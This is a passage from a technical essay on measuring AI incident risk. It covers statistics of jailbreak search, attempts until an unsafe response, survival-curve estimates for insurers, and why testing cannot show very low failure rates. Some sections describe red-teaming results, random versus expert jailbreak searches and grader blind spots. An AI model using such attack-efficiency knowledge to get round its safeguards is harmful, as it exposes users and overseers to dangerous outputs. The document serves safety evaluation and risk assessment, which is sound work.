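Some of the zeros may be wrong because the grading missed successful jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues used automated graders to classify each response as harmful or harmless, and checked them against 600 responses labelled by people. The graders wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the harmless responses, but they missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks overall and a third of those in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, a candidate that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fail the 75% test. They probably aren't spread evenly, because the older Grok 4.3 had 10 universal jailbreaks in biology under the same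 kind of grading. Still, the zeros for Grok 4.5 and Gemini in biology are weaker evidence than they seem.

The Grok results also show that a new version doesn't always take longer to jailbreak. Between versions 4.3 and 4.5, the number of biology jailbreaks fell from 10 to zero, while the number in each of the other four domains stayed about the same or rose.

### Random search and expert search

Timm and colleagues ran a second search, in which one experienced red-teamer put together 500 candidates from the same kit.

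| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random candidates | In 500 expert candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

An attacker targeting Gemini needs 56 candidates on average to find a jailbreak that works in at least one domain when drawing from the random pool, and about two when drawing from the expert's pool. The random search measures the share of all combinations that work, including many with building blocks that don't help or even make the jailbreak less likely to work. The expert used only building blocks with a good record, so the second search measures the share that work among combinations a knowledgeable attacker would try.

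The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as random search, but more efficiently. Across the ten pairings of a model (Grok or Gemini) with a domain, the success rates of the two searches had a rank correlation of 0.93. Random search is therefore a reasonable way to compare models, but a bad way to estimate how long a skilled attacker would take.

No candidate jailbroke Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure of the expert's 500 candidates is probably more reassuring than the failure of the 1,000 random ones, because the expert's success rate was 12 times the random rate against Grok and 26 times against Gemini. If Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had weaknesses of the same kind, the expert's candidates would have been much more likely to expose them.

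The two kinds of search also have different hazards. Each randomly drawn candidate has the same chance of success, so the hazard is constant and an exponential tail is reasonable. An expert's hazard falls if they try their best ideas first and rises if they learn from each failure. The institute's hours are hours of expert work, so there is no sound way to convert them into FAR.AI's dollars.

### Why unequal prompts produce a long tail

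An attacker who needs only one harmful answer can keep trying a single prompt instead of searching for a universal jailbreak. The incident time is then the number of attempts until the first success, and its mean depends heavily on how much prompts differ.

Suppose a prompt has a chance p of success on each attempt, and that attempts are independent. The probability that the first n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. As with the area under the fleet's curve, the mean is the sum of these probabilities:

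1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + ... = 1/p.

For a collection of prompts with different values of p, the mean number of attempts is therefore the *average of 1/p*, which is larger, often much larger, than 1 divided by the average p. Suppose half the prompts succeed on one attempt in 10 and the other half on one in 1,000. The average p is about 5%, and 1 divided by that is about 20 attempts, but the mean number of attempts is (10 + 1,000)/2 = 505.

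Statisticians often describe a spread of probabilities with a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). The parameter a controls how many prompts have a p close to zero, and a smaller a means more of them. Averaging 1/p over this density lowers the first exponent by one:

mean attempts = ∫ p^(a−2) × (1 − p)^(b−1) dp / ∫ p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) dp, with both integrals from 0 to 1.

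If a is greater than 1, the mean equals (a + b − 1)/(a − 1). If a is 1 or less, p^(a−2) grows so fast near zero that the integral in the numerator is infinite, and so is the mean. As with the log-logistic tail for the fleet, the mean is infinite even though every prompt eventually yields a jailbreak.

In each row below, the average p is 1%, so an attacker's very first attempt is equally likely to succeed.

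| Spread of p | Mean attempts | Prompts unbroken after 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (every p is 1%) | 100 | 0.004% |
| Beta, a = 10 | 111 | 0.1% |
| Beta, a = 2 | 199 | 2.7% |
| Beta, a = 1.5 | 298 | 4.7% |
| Beta, a = 1 | Infinite | 9.0% |
| Beta, a = 0.5 | Infinite | 22% |

The tail is long because the hazard, the chance that the next attempt succeeds, falls as the easy prompts are jailbroken. With a = 1, this chance is 1% on the first attempt but only 0.09% for a prompt on which 1,000 attempts have already failed.

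An exponential tail fitted to early attempts greatly underestimates how many prompts remain unbroken after many attempts. With a = 1, half the prompts are still unbroken after 100 attempts. An exponential curve through that point predicts that 0.09% will be unbroken after 1,000, but the true share is about 100 times larger. A restricted mean over a fixed number of attempts, like the one Talokar and colleagues use for jailbreaks, is finite regardless of the spread.

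### The hardest prompt in the sample

When p follows a Beta distribution, the share of prompts still unbroken after n attempts eventually falls as a power law, in proportion to n^(−a). Some researchers have reported this pattern in real attacks, while others have reported that it gives way to a much faster exponential fall. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment*, based on tests of small open-weight models, that neither description is right for the whole population of prompts.

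The exponential part can arise simply because the sample of prompts is finite. For P prompts, the unbroken share is

S(n) = [(1 − p₁)^n + (1 − p₂)^n + ... ] / P.

Each term falls exponentially, and the term with the smallest p falls most slowly. After enough attempts the other terms are negligible, and the curve is effectively (1 − p)^n / P, where p is the value for the hardest prompt. In Biroli's data, the curve switched to this form after roughly 1/p attempts. When Biroli took random subsets of the prompts, the switch came later in larger subsets, as expected if sample size causes it.

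The exponential part shows that the hazard settles to a constant and the mean is finite for the prompts in the sample, but this may not hold for other prompts. In a sample of 400 prompts drawn from the spread with a = 1 in the table, the hardest will typically need about 57,000 attempts, which alone adds about 140 to the sample's mean. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds about 230 attempts to the typical sample mean, without limit.

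Biroli also found no fixed power, as the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after a few hundred. Instead of a Beta distribution, Biroli assumes that the logarithm of p is roughly normally distributed, which implies fewer prompts with p extremely close to zero. The mean of 1/p is always finite under this assumption but can be infinite under a Beta distribution. For a model with 7 billion parameters, Biroli's fitted values imply a mean of about 380 attempts, compared with 81 for a typical prompt.

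It is hard to choose between Biroli's curve and the Beta curve using data from early attempts. Biroli fitted both to the first 100 attempts on two models and compared their predictions with results up to 10,000. On the smaller model, the curves were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. Over the full range after the first 100, the predicted share of unbroken prompts was typically off by a factor of 1.2 with Biroli's curve and 1.7 to 1.9 with the Beta curve. This is good evidence for Biroli's curve over that range, but the mean also depends on prompts that survive all 10,000 attempts. Under stricter grading, up to 43 of the 400 prompts did.

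Biroli treats unbroken prompts as censored instead of dropping them. For one model, dropping the prompts that were too hard to fit individually would have made the typical chance of success look twice as high. The absolute figures also need caution because people who checked a sample of the responses that the main automated judge had flagged on one model agreed that only 14% were harmful. The figure for the stricter judge was 79%, and Biroli's curve still predicted well with that judge's labels.

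### A lower bound from a limited number of samples

Unsafe responses can also occur without an attacker, as when someone sends an ordinary prompt many times and eventually gets a toxic reply. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) count the responses a model generates for a prompt until the first unsafe one. If each response has a one-in-a-million chance of being unsafe and the tester can generate only ten, the count will almost certainly be censored, meaning the tester knows only that it is greater than ten.

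They calculate a number L for each new prompt instead of estimating the mean. For about 90% of prompts, the first unsafe response comes no earlier than response L. This avoids most of the trouble with the tail, because it depends only on the prompts that fail soonest. In the Beta example with a = 1, the mean is infinite, but 90% of prompts produce no unsafe response in the first 11 attempts, so L is 12.

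The method has two stages. First, a regression model learns from a training set to predict how soon each prompt will produce an unsafe response. It might predict the number of responses after which a prompt has a 10% chance of having produced an unsafe one. Such predictions can be badly wrong, so the second stage corrects them using a separate set of *calibration* prompts.

Suppose the second stage has 1,000 calibration prompts. Each needs 100 responses for a useful check, but the budget covers only 40,000 responses. The researchers pick 400 prompts at random and generate up to 100 responses for each, stopping at the first unsafe one. Each of the 400 counts as 2.5 prompts, much as Efron's weights let the remaining systems represent those that had left. If 30 of them gave an unsafe response before the 50th, the estimated share of prompts that fail before a bound of 50 is 30 × 2.5/1,000 = 7.5%.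 If 40 did so before the 64th, the estimated share for a bound of 64 is 10%. The largest acceptable bound is then 64. In the real method, the bound differs from prompt to prompt, and the calibration moves all the bounds up or down together by changing the percentile that the regression predicts.

Unlike in most survival studies, the researchers control the censoring here, so they know the weights exactly. The only requirement is that they fix each prompt's budget before seeing any of its responses. If they sampled extra responses for prompts that had started to look dangerous, the censoring would become informative.

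Davidov and colleagues can, however, use the predictions to allocate the response budget well. They give each prompt either enough responses for a useful check or none, since a half-finished check gives no information about the higher bounds. They choose the chance of checking each prompt to minimize the average weight. This chance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses needed, up to a maximum of 1. For example, a prompt that needs 100 times as many responses is checked a tenth as often.

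Their theorem says that, with probability 1 − δ over the calibration data, the share of new prompts that meet their bound is at least

90% − √((2γ² + 5) × log(1/δ) / n),

where n is the number of calibration prompts and γ is the largest weight. With about 20,000 calibration prompts and δ at 5%, the guarantee is 87% if every prompt is checked, so that all weights are 1, and only 72% if some prompts have a weight of 10. It holds for any language model, however poor the regression, and even if successive responses to a prompt depend on one another. But it requires new prompts to come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts.

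Davidov and colleagues first tested the method on 100,000 simulated prompts, nine-tenths of which had a high chance of producing an unsafe response. The uncorrected predictions missed the 90% target. A simpler scheme, which set the budgets without using the prompts, fell far short of the target when the budget was small and overshot it when the budget was large. The optimised scheme stayed close to 90% at every budget and varied the least across 20 runs.

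They then had a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, generate about 30 million completions of 99,442 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of half-finished sentences. An automated classifier labelled each completion as toxic or not. The uncorrected bounds were too low this time, and more than 90% of prompts passed them without a toxic completion. The simpler scheme again gave invalid bounds at small budgets. The optimised scheme stayed near 90% at every budget and gave higher, more useful bounds as the budget grew.

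The 90% is an average over all prompts, so an operator can't pick out the prompts with the highest bounds and assume that 90% of those will meet them. The classifier's mistakes also affect the bounds, because Davidov and colleagues treated its labels as correct. For jailbreaks, the biggest obstacle is the requirement that new prompts resemble the old ones. Ordinary users' prompts may stay roughly similar from one month to the next, but attackers look for prompts unlike any that the developer has tested.

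## Choosing what to report when few systems have failed

A figure reported to an insurer or a manager should match the decision it will inform. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made this point about computers in aircraft, trains and power stations in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They suggest using a failure rate for a system that works continuously and, for an emergency shutdown system, the chance that it fails when called upon. Flight-control software is most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour. By the same reasoning, a rate per payment might suit an AI agent that makes payments.

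The fleet's log supports some figures much better than others.

| Decision | Figure to report | Estimate for the fleet | Needs an assumed tail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price a one-year policy on a new system | Chance of an incident within 12 months | 11.1% | No |
| Set aside money for 200 new systems | Number with an incident in their first year | 22 | No |
| Choose between two versions | Ratio of their incident rates at the same ages | Depends on the split | No |
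| Compare lifetime costs | Mean time to incident | 107 months, if the hazard is constant | Yes |

### A contract year

An insurer who covers a new system for a year needs the probability that it has an incident within 12 months, 1 − S(12). This is 11.1%, with a 95% interval from 8.6% to 13.5%. The log covers all 12 months. If the fleet runs on 20 model versions with the correlation of 0.1 used earlier, the interval widens to about 5–17%.

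The estimate applies only to a system's first year. When the customer renews, the insurer needs the chance of an incident in the second year, which ranges from 7% to 19% across the four tails compared earlier.

Some customers may prefer a promised period to a percentage. The fleet's curve supports the claim that at least 90% of systems reach month 10 without an incident, provided that systems left the log for reasons unrelated to risk and that the pattern of departures is known. *Conformalized Survival Analysis* (Candès, Lei and Ren, 2021) proved that if the pattern is unknown, a calibrated lower bound that holds for every distribution can only be a bound on the *logged* times. For the fleet, that bound would be month 4.

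### The number of incidents across a fleet

An insurer that covers 200 new systems can expect about 22 of them (200 × 0.111) to have an incident in the first year. The actual number will differ, partly by chance and partly because 11.1% is an estimate. Together these give a standard deviation of about 5, so a range of 12 to 32 would be normal.

That range assumes independent failures. If all 200 systems instead run on one model and their failures have a correlation of 0.1, the expected number is still 22, but the share that fails varies a great deal from one such fleet to another. A Beta distribution for that share with parameters 1 and 8 matches this average and correlation. With that distribution, one fleet in 20 would have more than about 60 systems with an incident. The insurer can base the premium on 22, but needs reserves for a much worse year.

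### The incident rate and its interval

The fleet had 81 incidents in 8,678 system-months, a rate of 9.3 per 1,000 system-months. A rate is useful when policies run for different lengths of time, because the insurer can multiply it by the planned exposure. For 500 system-months of cover on systems in their first year, the expected number of first incidents is about 4.7.

Under a constant hazard, the variance of the estimated rate is the rate squared divided by the number of incidents (Kearns et al., 2019). With 81 incidents, the standard error is therefore 1/√81, or 11%, of the rate. This percentage depends on the number of incidents, so a thousand incident-free systems add little precision unless some of them eventually fail. The exact 95% interval, based on a Poisson distribution for the number of incidents, is 7.4 to 11.6 per 1,000.

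For the constant-hazard mean of 107 months, the matching interval is about 86 to 135 months. This interval accounts only for sampling error, so it excludes the means of 45 and 324 months calculated with two of the other tails.

Kearns and colleagues recommend that analysts justify the hazard they assume after the data end, and that their uncertainty reflect every model structure that could be appropriate. The simplest way to show that uncertainty for the fleet is to report the means from several tails side by side. Averaging them would require a weight for each tail, and the log provides no basis for choosing the weights.

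### Comparing two versions

An operator can compare two versions over the same ages without estimating the tail of the time-to-incident distribution. Suppose two versions were each observed for 4,339 system-months, with 51 incidents in version 1 and 30 in version 2. The ratio of the rates is 30/51 = 0.59. The standard error of its logarithm is √(1/51 + 1/30) = 0.23, which gives a 95% interval for the ratio from 0.37 to 0.92. Version 2 probably had the lower rate in its first year. The operator would have to assume that the ratio stays the same for years to conclude that version 2's mean time to an incident is also 1.7 times as long.

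What if the new version has had no incidents at all? *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* observes that researchers often blame the sample size in such cases, even though a moderate number of events in the other group can make the difference clear. Suppose that the old fleet is the one in the example and that a new version has run for 1,000 system-months without an incident. If both had the same constant rate, each of the 81 incidents would have had a chance of 8,678/9,678 of happening in the old fleet. The chance that all 81 did so is

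(8,678/9,678)^81 = 0.00015,

or about one in 7,000. The same reasoning puts the new version's rate below a third of the old one, with 95% confidence.

But if the 1,000 system-months came from 500 systems that ran for two months each, this comparison is worthless, because the old fleet had no incidents in its first two months either.

### Bounds over a longer horizon

An insurer who wants to look beyond one year can ask for a restricted mean over, say, five years. The reasoning that gave a range of 11.4 to 107.4 months over ten years puts the 60-month restricted mean between

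11.4 and 11.4 + 0.889 × 48 = 54.1 months,

whatever the tail. Chance error in the first year widens the range only slightly, to about 11.3–55.4 months.

The table sets these bounds beside the results for the four tails compared earlier, which all pass through S(12).

| Horizon | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Range across the four tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 11.4 | 22.1 | 21.1–21.7 |
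| 60 months | 11.4 | 54.1 | 38–49 |
| 120 months | 11.4 | 107.4 | 45–86 |
| None (full mean) | 11.4 | Infinite | 45–infinite |

A finite horizon limits the error that a wrong tail can cause. The full means under two of the tails differ without limit, but with a 60-month horizon the means are 45 and 47 months. With a two-year horizon the choice of tail hardly matters, although the bounds are still wide because they allow for every surviving system to fail at once.

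An operator can narrow the bounds by making an assumption that the insurer can question. Suppose both agree that the monthly hazard after the first year will stay between half and twice its first-year average of 0.98%. The 60-month restricted mean then lies between 39 and 49 months, and the full mean between 57 and 193 months. Engineers can discuss whether a patch or a new attack might push the hazard outside those limits.

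### When there have been no incidents

Suppose now that the fleet had run for the same 8,678 system-months without a single incident. Dividing exposure by incidents would give an infinite mean, but we can still calculate a lower bound. With a constant hazard h, the chance of no incidents in an exposure E is exp(−hE). Hazards for which this chance is below 5% are hard to reconcile with the log, which leaves

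exp(−hE) ≥ 0.05, so h ≤ 3.0/E, and the mean is at least E/3.0.

With no incidents in the fleet's 8,678 system-months, the mean time to an incident is at least 8,678/3.0, or about 2,900 months, with 95% confidence. This is the rule of three again, with system-months in place of attempted jailbreaks. The bound falls quickly once incidents occur.

| Incidents in 8,678 system-months | Lower bound on the mean (95% confidence) |
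|---|---|
| 0 | 2,900 months |
| 1 | 1,830 months |
| 2 | 1,380 months |
| 5 | 830 months |
| 10 | 510 months |

The bound also depends on the confidence level. With zero incidents, it is about 1,900 months at 99% confidence and 12,500 months at 50%, so a bound quoted without its level means little. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a version of the formula for levels other than 95%.

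Treating the bound as an estimate is also a mistake. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance has drug companies use the rule of three to classify some side effects that first appear after a drug goes on sale. This can make a side effect look more common than it is.

The bound can make systems look safer than they are, as it would have for this fleet. Just before the first incidents at month 3, the fleet had run for about 3,000 system-months without one. An operator who applied the formula then would have reported, with 95% confidence, a mean of more than 1,000 months. Then 40 systems failed, and by the end of the year the estimate was 107 months. The formula treats 1,000 systems watched for three months as equivalent to ten systems watched for 25 years, which is right only if the hazard doesn't change with age.

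Missed incidents also weaken the bound. When a drug trial reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If a monitor catches only 62% of incidents, as in the cloud services mentioned earlier, the bound drops in proportion, from 2,900 months to 1,800.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that testing use the same version of the software that the reliability claim covers. If a supplier replaced the model halfway through the fleet's exposure, only the second half counts towards a claim about the new model, and it supports a bound of only 1,450 months. The evidence is also weaker if all 1,000 systems share an undiscovered flaw, because their incident-free months are then closer to one test repeated 1,000 times than to 1,000 independent tests.

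Part of the claim holds even if the hazard is not constant. If 418 systems ran for the full year without an incident, and others left for unrelated reasons, the chance of an incident in the first year is below about 0.7% with 95% confidence. That is probably all the insurer needs for a one-year policy.

### Why testing cannot show very low rates

Safety engineers have long known that a record without failures is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

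How long would a test have to run to show this? Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the hazard is constant, and before the test we regarded every value of the hazard as equally plausible. After the test, the probability density of the hazard is t₀ × exp(−t₀h). Averaging exp(−ht) over it gives the chance of a further t hours without failure:

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t = t₀, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a failure-free test of a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

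This formula is also a log-logistic curve with an infinite mean, so someone who starts from that kind of ignorance and sees no failures can calculate a median but not a mean, even if they know the hazard is constant. For the fleet with no incidents, the formula gives a single system a 99.9% chance of going another year without one, but the chance that 1,000 such systems all do so is 42%.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate how long a test would take to produce its first failure. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour mission is one in a billion, the mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testing one unit would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 units at once would take 114 years.

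Fixing bugs during the test doesn't make the required testing time practical. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 as engineers corrected faults. Meanwhile, total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364, or from 22 to 70 times the mean. The faults that cause the most frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated a similar trend for six programs and found that just finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

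Testing faster than real time can help. In Butler and Finelli's example, if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs the full 1.14 million years of testing, but one that receives a single input a day needs 1.3 years. They warn that slower systems usually take longer per test, and that someone has to judge whether each answer was right. In the retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini say that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but that doubts about the test environment and the grading then matter more. AI developers have the same problem, because they can generate millions of responses but depend on automated graders that miss some of the harmful ones.

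The best-known version of the argument concerns driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, start from the American death rate in 2013 of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse, it would have to cover

log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.0000000109) = 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the cars would have to be involved in about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. The fleet's 81 incidents come close to that standard of precision, but only because its incidents are so much more common.

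*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo based their estimates of billions of miles on a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from an exact formula. That figure applies only to deaths. Reported injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough.

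Waymo's cars have since driven 271 million miles without a human driver, nearly the distance that Kalra and Paddock considered infeasible to drive before release. Reaching that total required a commercial service that carried passengers on public roads, and the software changed during that time. In a December 2025 exchange on *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman called the RAND paper dated and said that later work had explored further limits to such calculations.

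Most AI incidents, like the fleet's, are frequent enough to measure, so the argument applies only to the worst ones. To show with 95% confidence that a particular kind of disaster happens less than once in 10,000 system-years, an operator of 1,000 systems would have to run them for 30 years without seeing it.

### What prior evidence can add

Engineers judge a system by how it was built and what safeguards it has, as well as by its test record, and Bayesian methods can combine all of this information. But when there are few failures or none, the result depends heavily on the prior, the probabilities assigned before the test.

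Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore ask the assessor for very little. The assessor gives a probability θ that the failure rate already meets an engineering goal ε, along with a floor below which the rate can't go. Many priors fit those statements, and the method uses whichever one gives the least favourable answer. When there have been no failures, the worst case puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the remainder just above p, the limit that the assessor hopes to demonstrate. For a confidence c, the exposure needed is then approximately

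n = log[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε).

If p is the human death rate and the goal is 100 times lower, an assessor who is 90% sure that the system meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. No amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the goal.

For the imaginary fleet with no incidents and a goal close to zero, the formula gives a lower bound on the mean of about 11,600 months if the operator was 90% sure beforehand, 2,900 months if 50% sure and 1,700 months if 10% sure. The log is the same in all three cases, so most of the argument is about whether the operator was justified in being 90% sure.

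Littlewood and Strigini doubt that there is often good reason to be confident in advance that a system meets its target. If all we knew was that n earlier products from the same process had met their targets, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Being 90% sure therefore takes eight successes in a row with closely similar products, and someone must have verified that all eight met their targets, which is hard to do. Zhao and colleagues would instead base this confidence on a simple safety subsystem that engineers can check by conventional methods. That seems more promising for AI agents too, because a fixed spending limit is far easier to verify than the model it constrains.

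A strong prior loses its advantage after a failure. To support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, the assessor who began with 90% confidence in the goal needs 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.2 billion for a standard Bayesian calculation that starts from a uniform prior. Updating the system also requires more miles. If version A has completed its 69 million miles and the assessor is 99% sure that version B is no worse, version B needs another 19 million. If the assessor is only 80% sure, version B needs 170 million, more than version A needed from scratch, because the original 90% confidence in the goal no longer counts toward B.

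An assumption that is cautious for one reported figure may not be cautious for another. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst-case prior for the *expected* failure rate isn't the worst case for confidence in a *limit* on that rate, and that using one in place of the other makes the result too optimistic. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) find a similar problem with incomplete failure records. They consider a monitor that can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a danger. If the log records four failures but not their kind, attempts to use it cautiously can still produce dangerously optimistic claims. An AI operator whose log doesn't distinguish wrongly blocked requests from harmful answers should expect the same problem.

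### A model report

The fleet's operator could give the insurer this paragraph:

> The operator followed 1,000 customer deployments from launch for up to 12 months (8,678 system-months), and 81 had a first leak of private data. The estimated chance of a leak within a year of launch is 11.1% (95% interval 8.6–13.5%, or about 5–17% if deployments on the same model tend to fail together). If 30 withdrawals of uncertain cause narrowly prevented leaks, the estimate is 14.7%. On average, a deployment was free of leaks for 11.4 of its first 12 months. The data do not determine the mean time to a first leak, because 89% of deployments were still expected to be free of leaks when observation ended. A constant hazard would give a mean of 107 months, but other assumptions about the hazard after 12 months give anything from 45 months to no finite mean.

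### A checklist for someone else's figure

- What counted as an incident, and did the operator decide that before looking at the log?
- Does time run from launch, and would requests or tasks be a better measure than months?
- How many incidents and how much exposure lie behind the figure? With fewer than about 100 incidents, the margin of error on a rate is at least 20% either way.
- Why did observation of the other systems end? Ask for the result if the doubtful departures had been incidents.
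- How high was the survival curve when the data ran out, and how much of the mean therefore comes from the tail?
- Is the "mean" suspiciously close to the longest follow-up? It may be a restricted mean without its horizon.
- Which tail did the analyst use, and what do two others give? Be wary if the margin of error doesn't grow as the forecast extends further into the future.
- Do the systems share a model, and does the margin of error allow for it?
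- If there were no incidents, how old were the systems, did they all run the current version, and who would have noticed a failure?
- Does the figure cover the period that the decision covers? A buyer with a one-year contract can ignore the lifetime mean and ask for the one-year chance.
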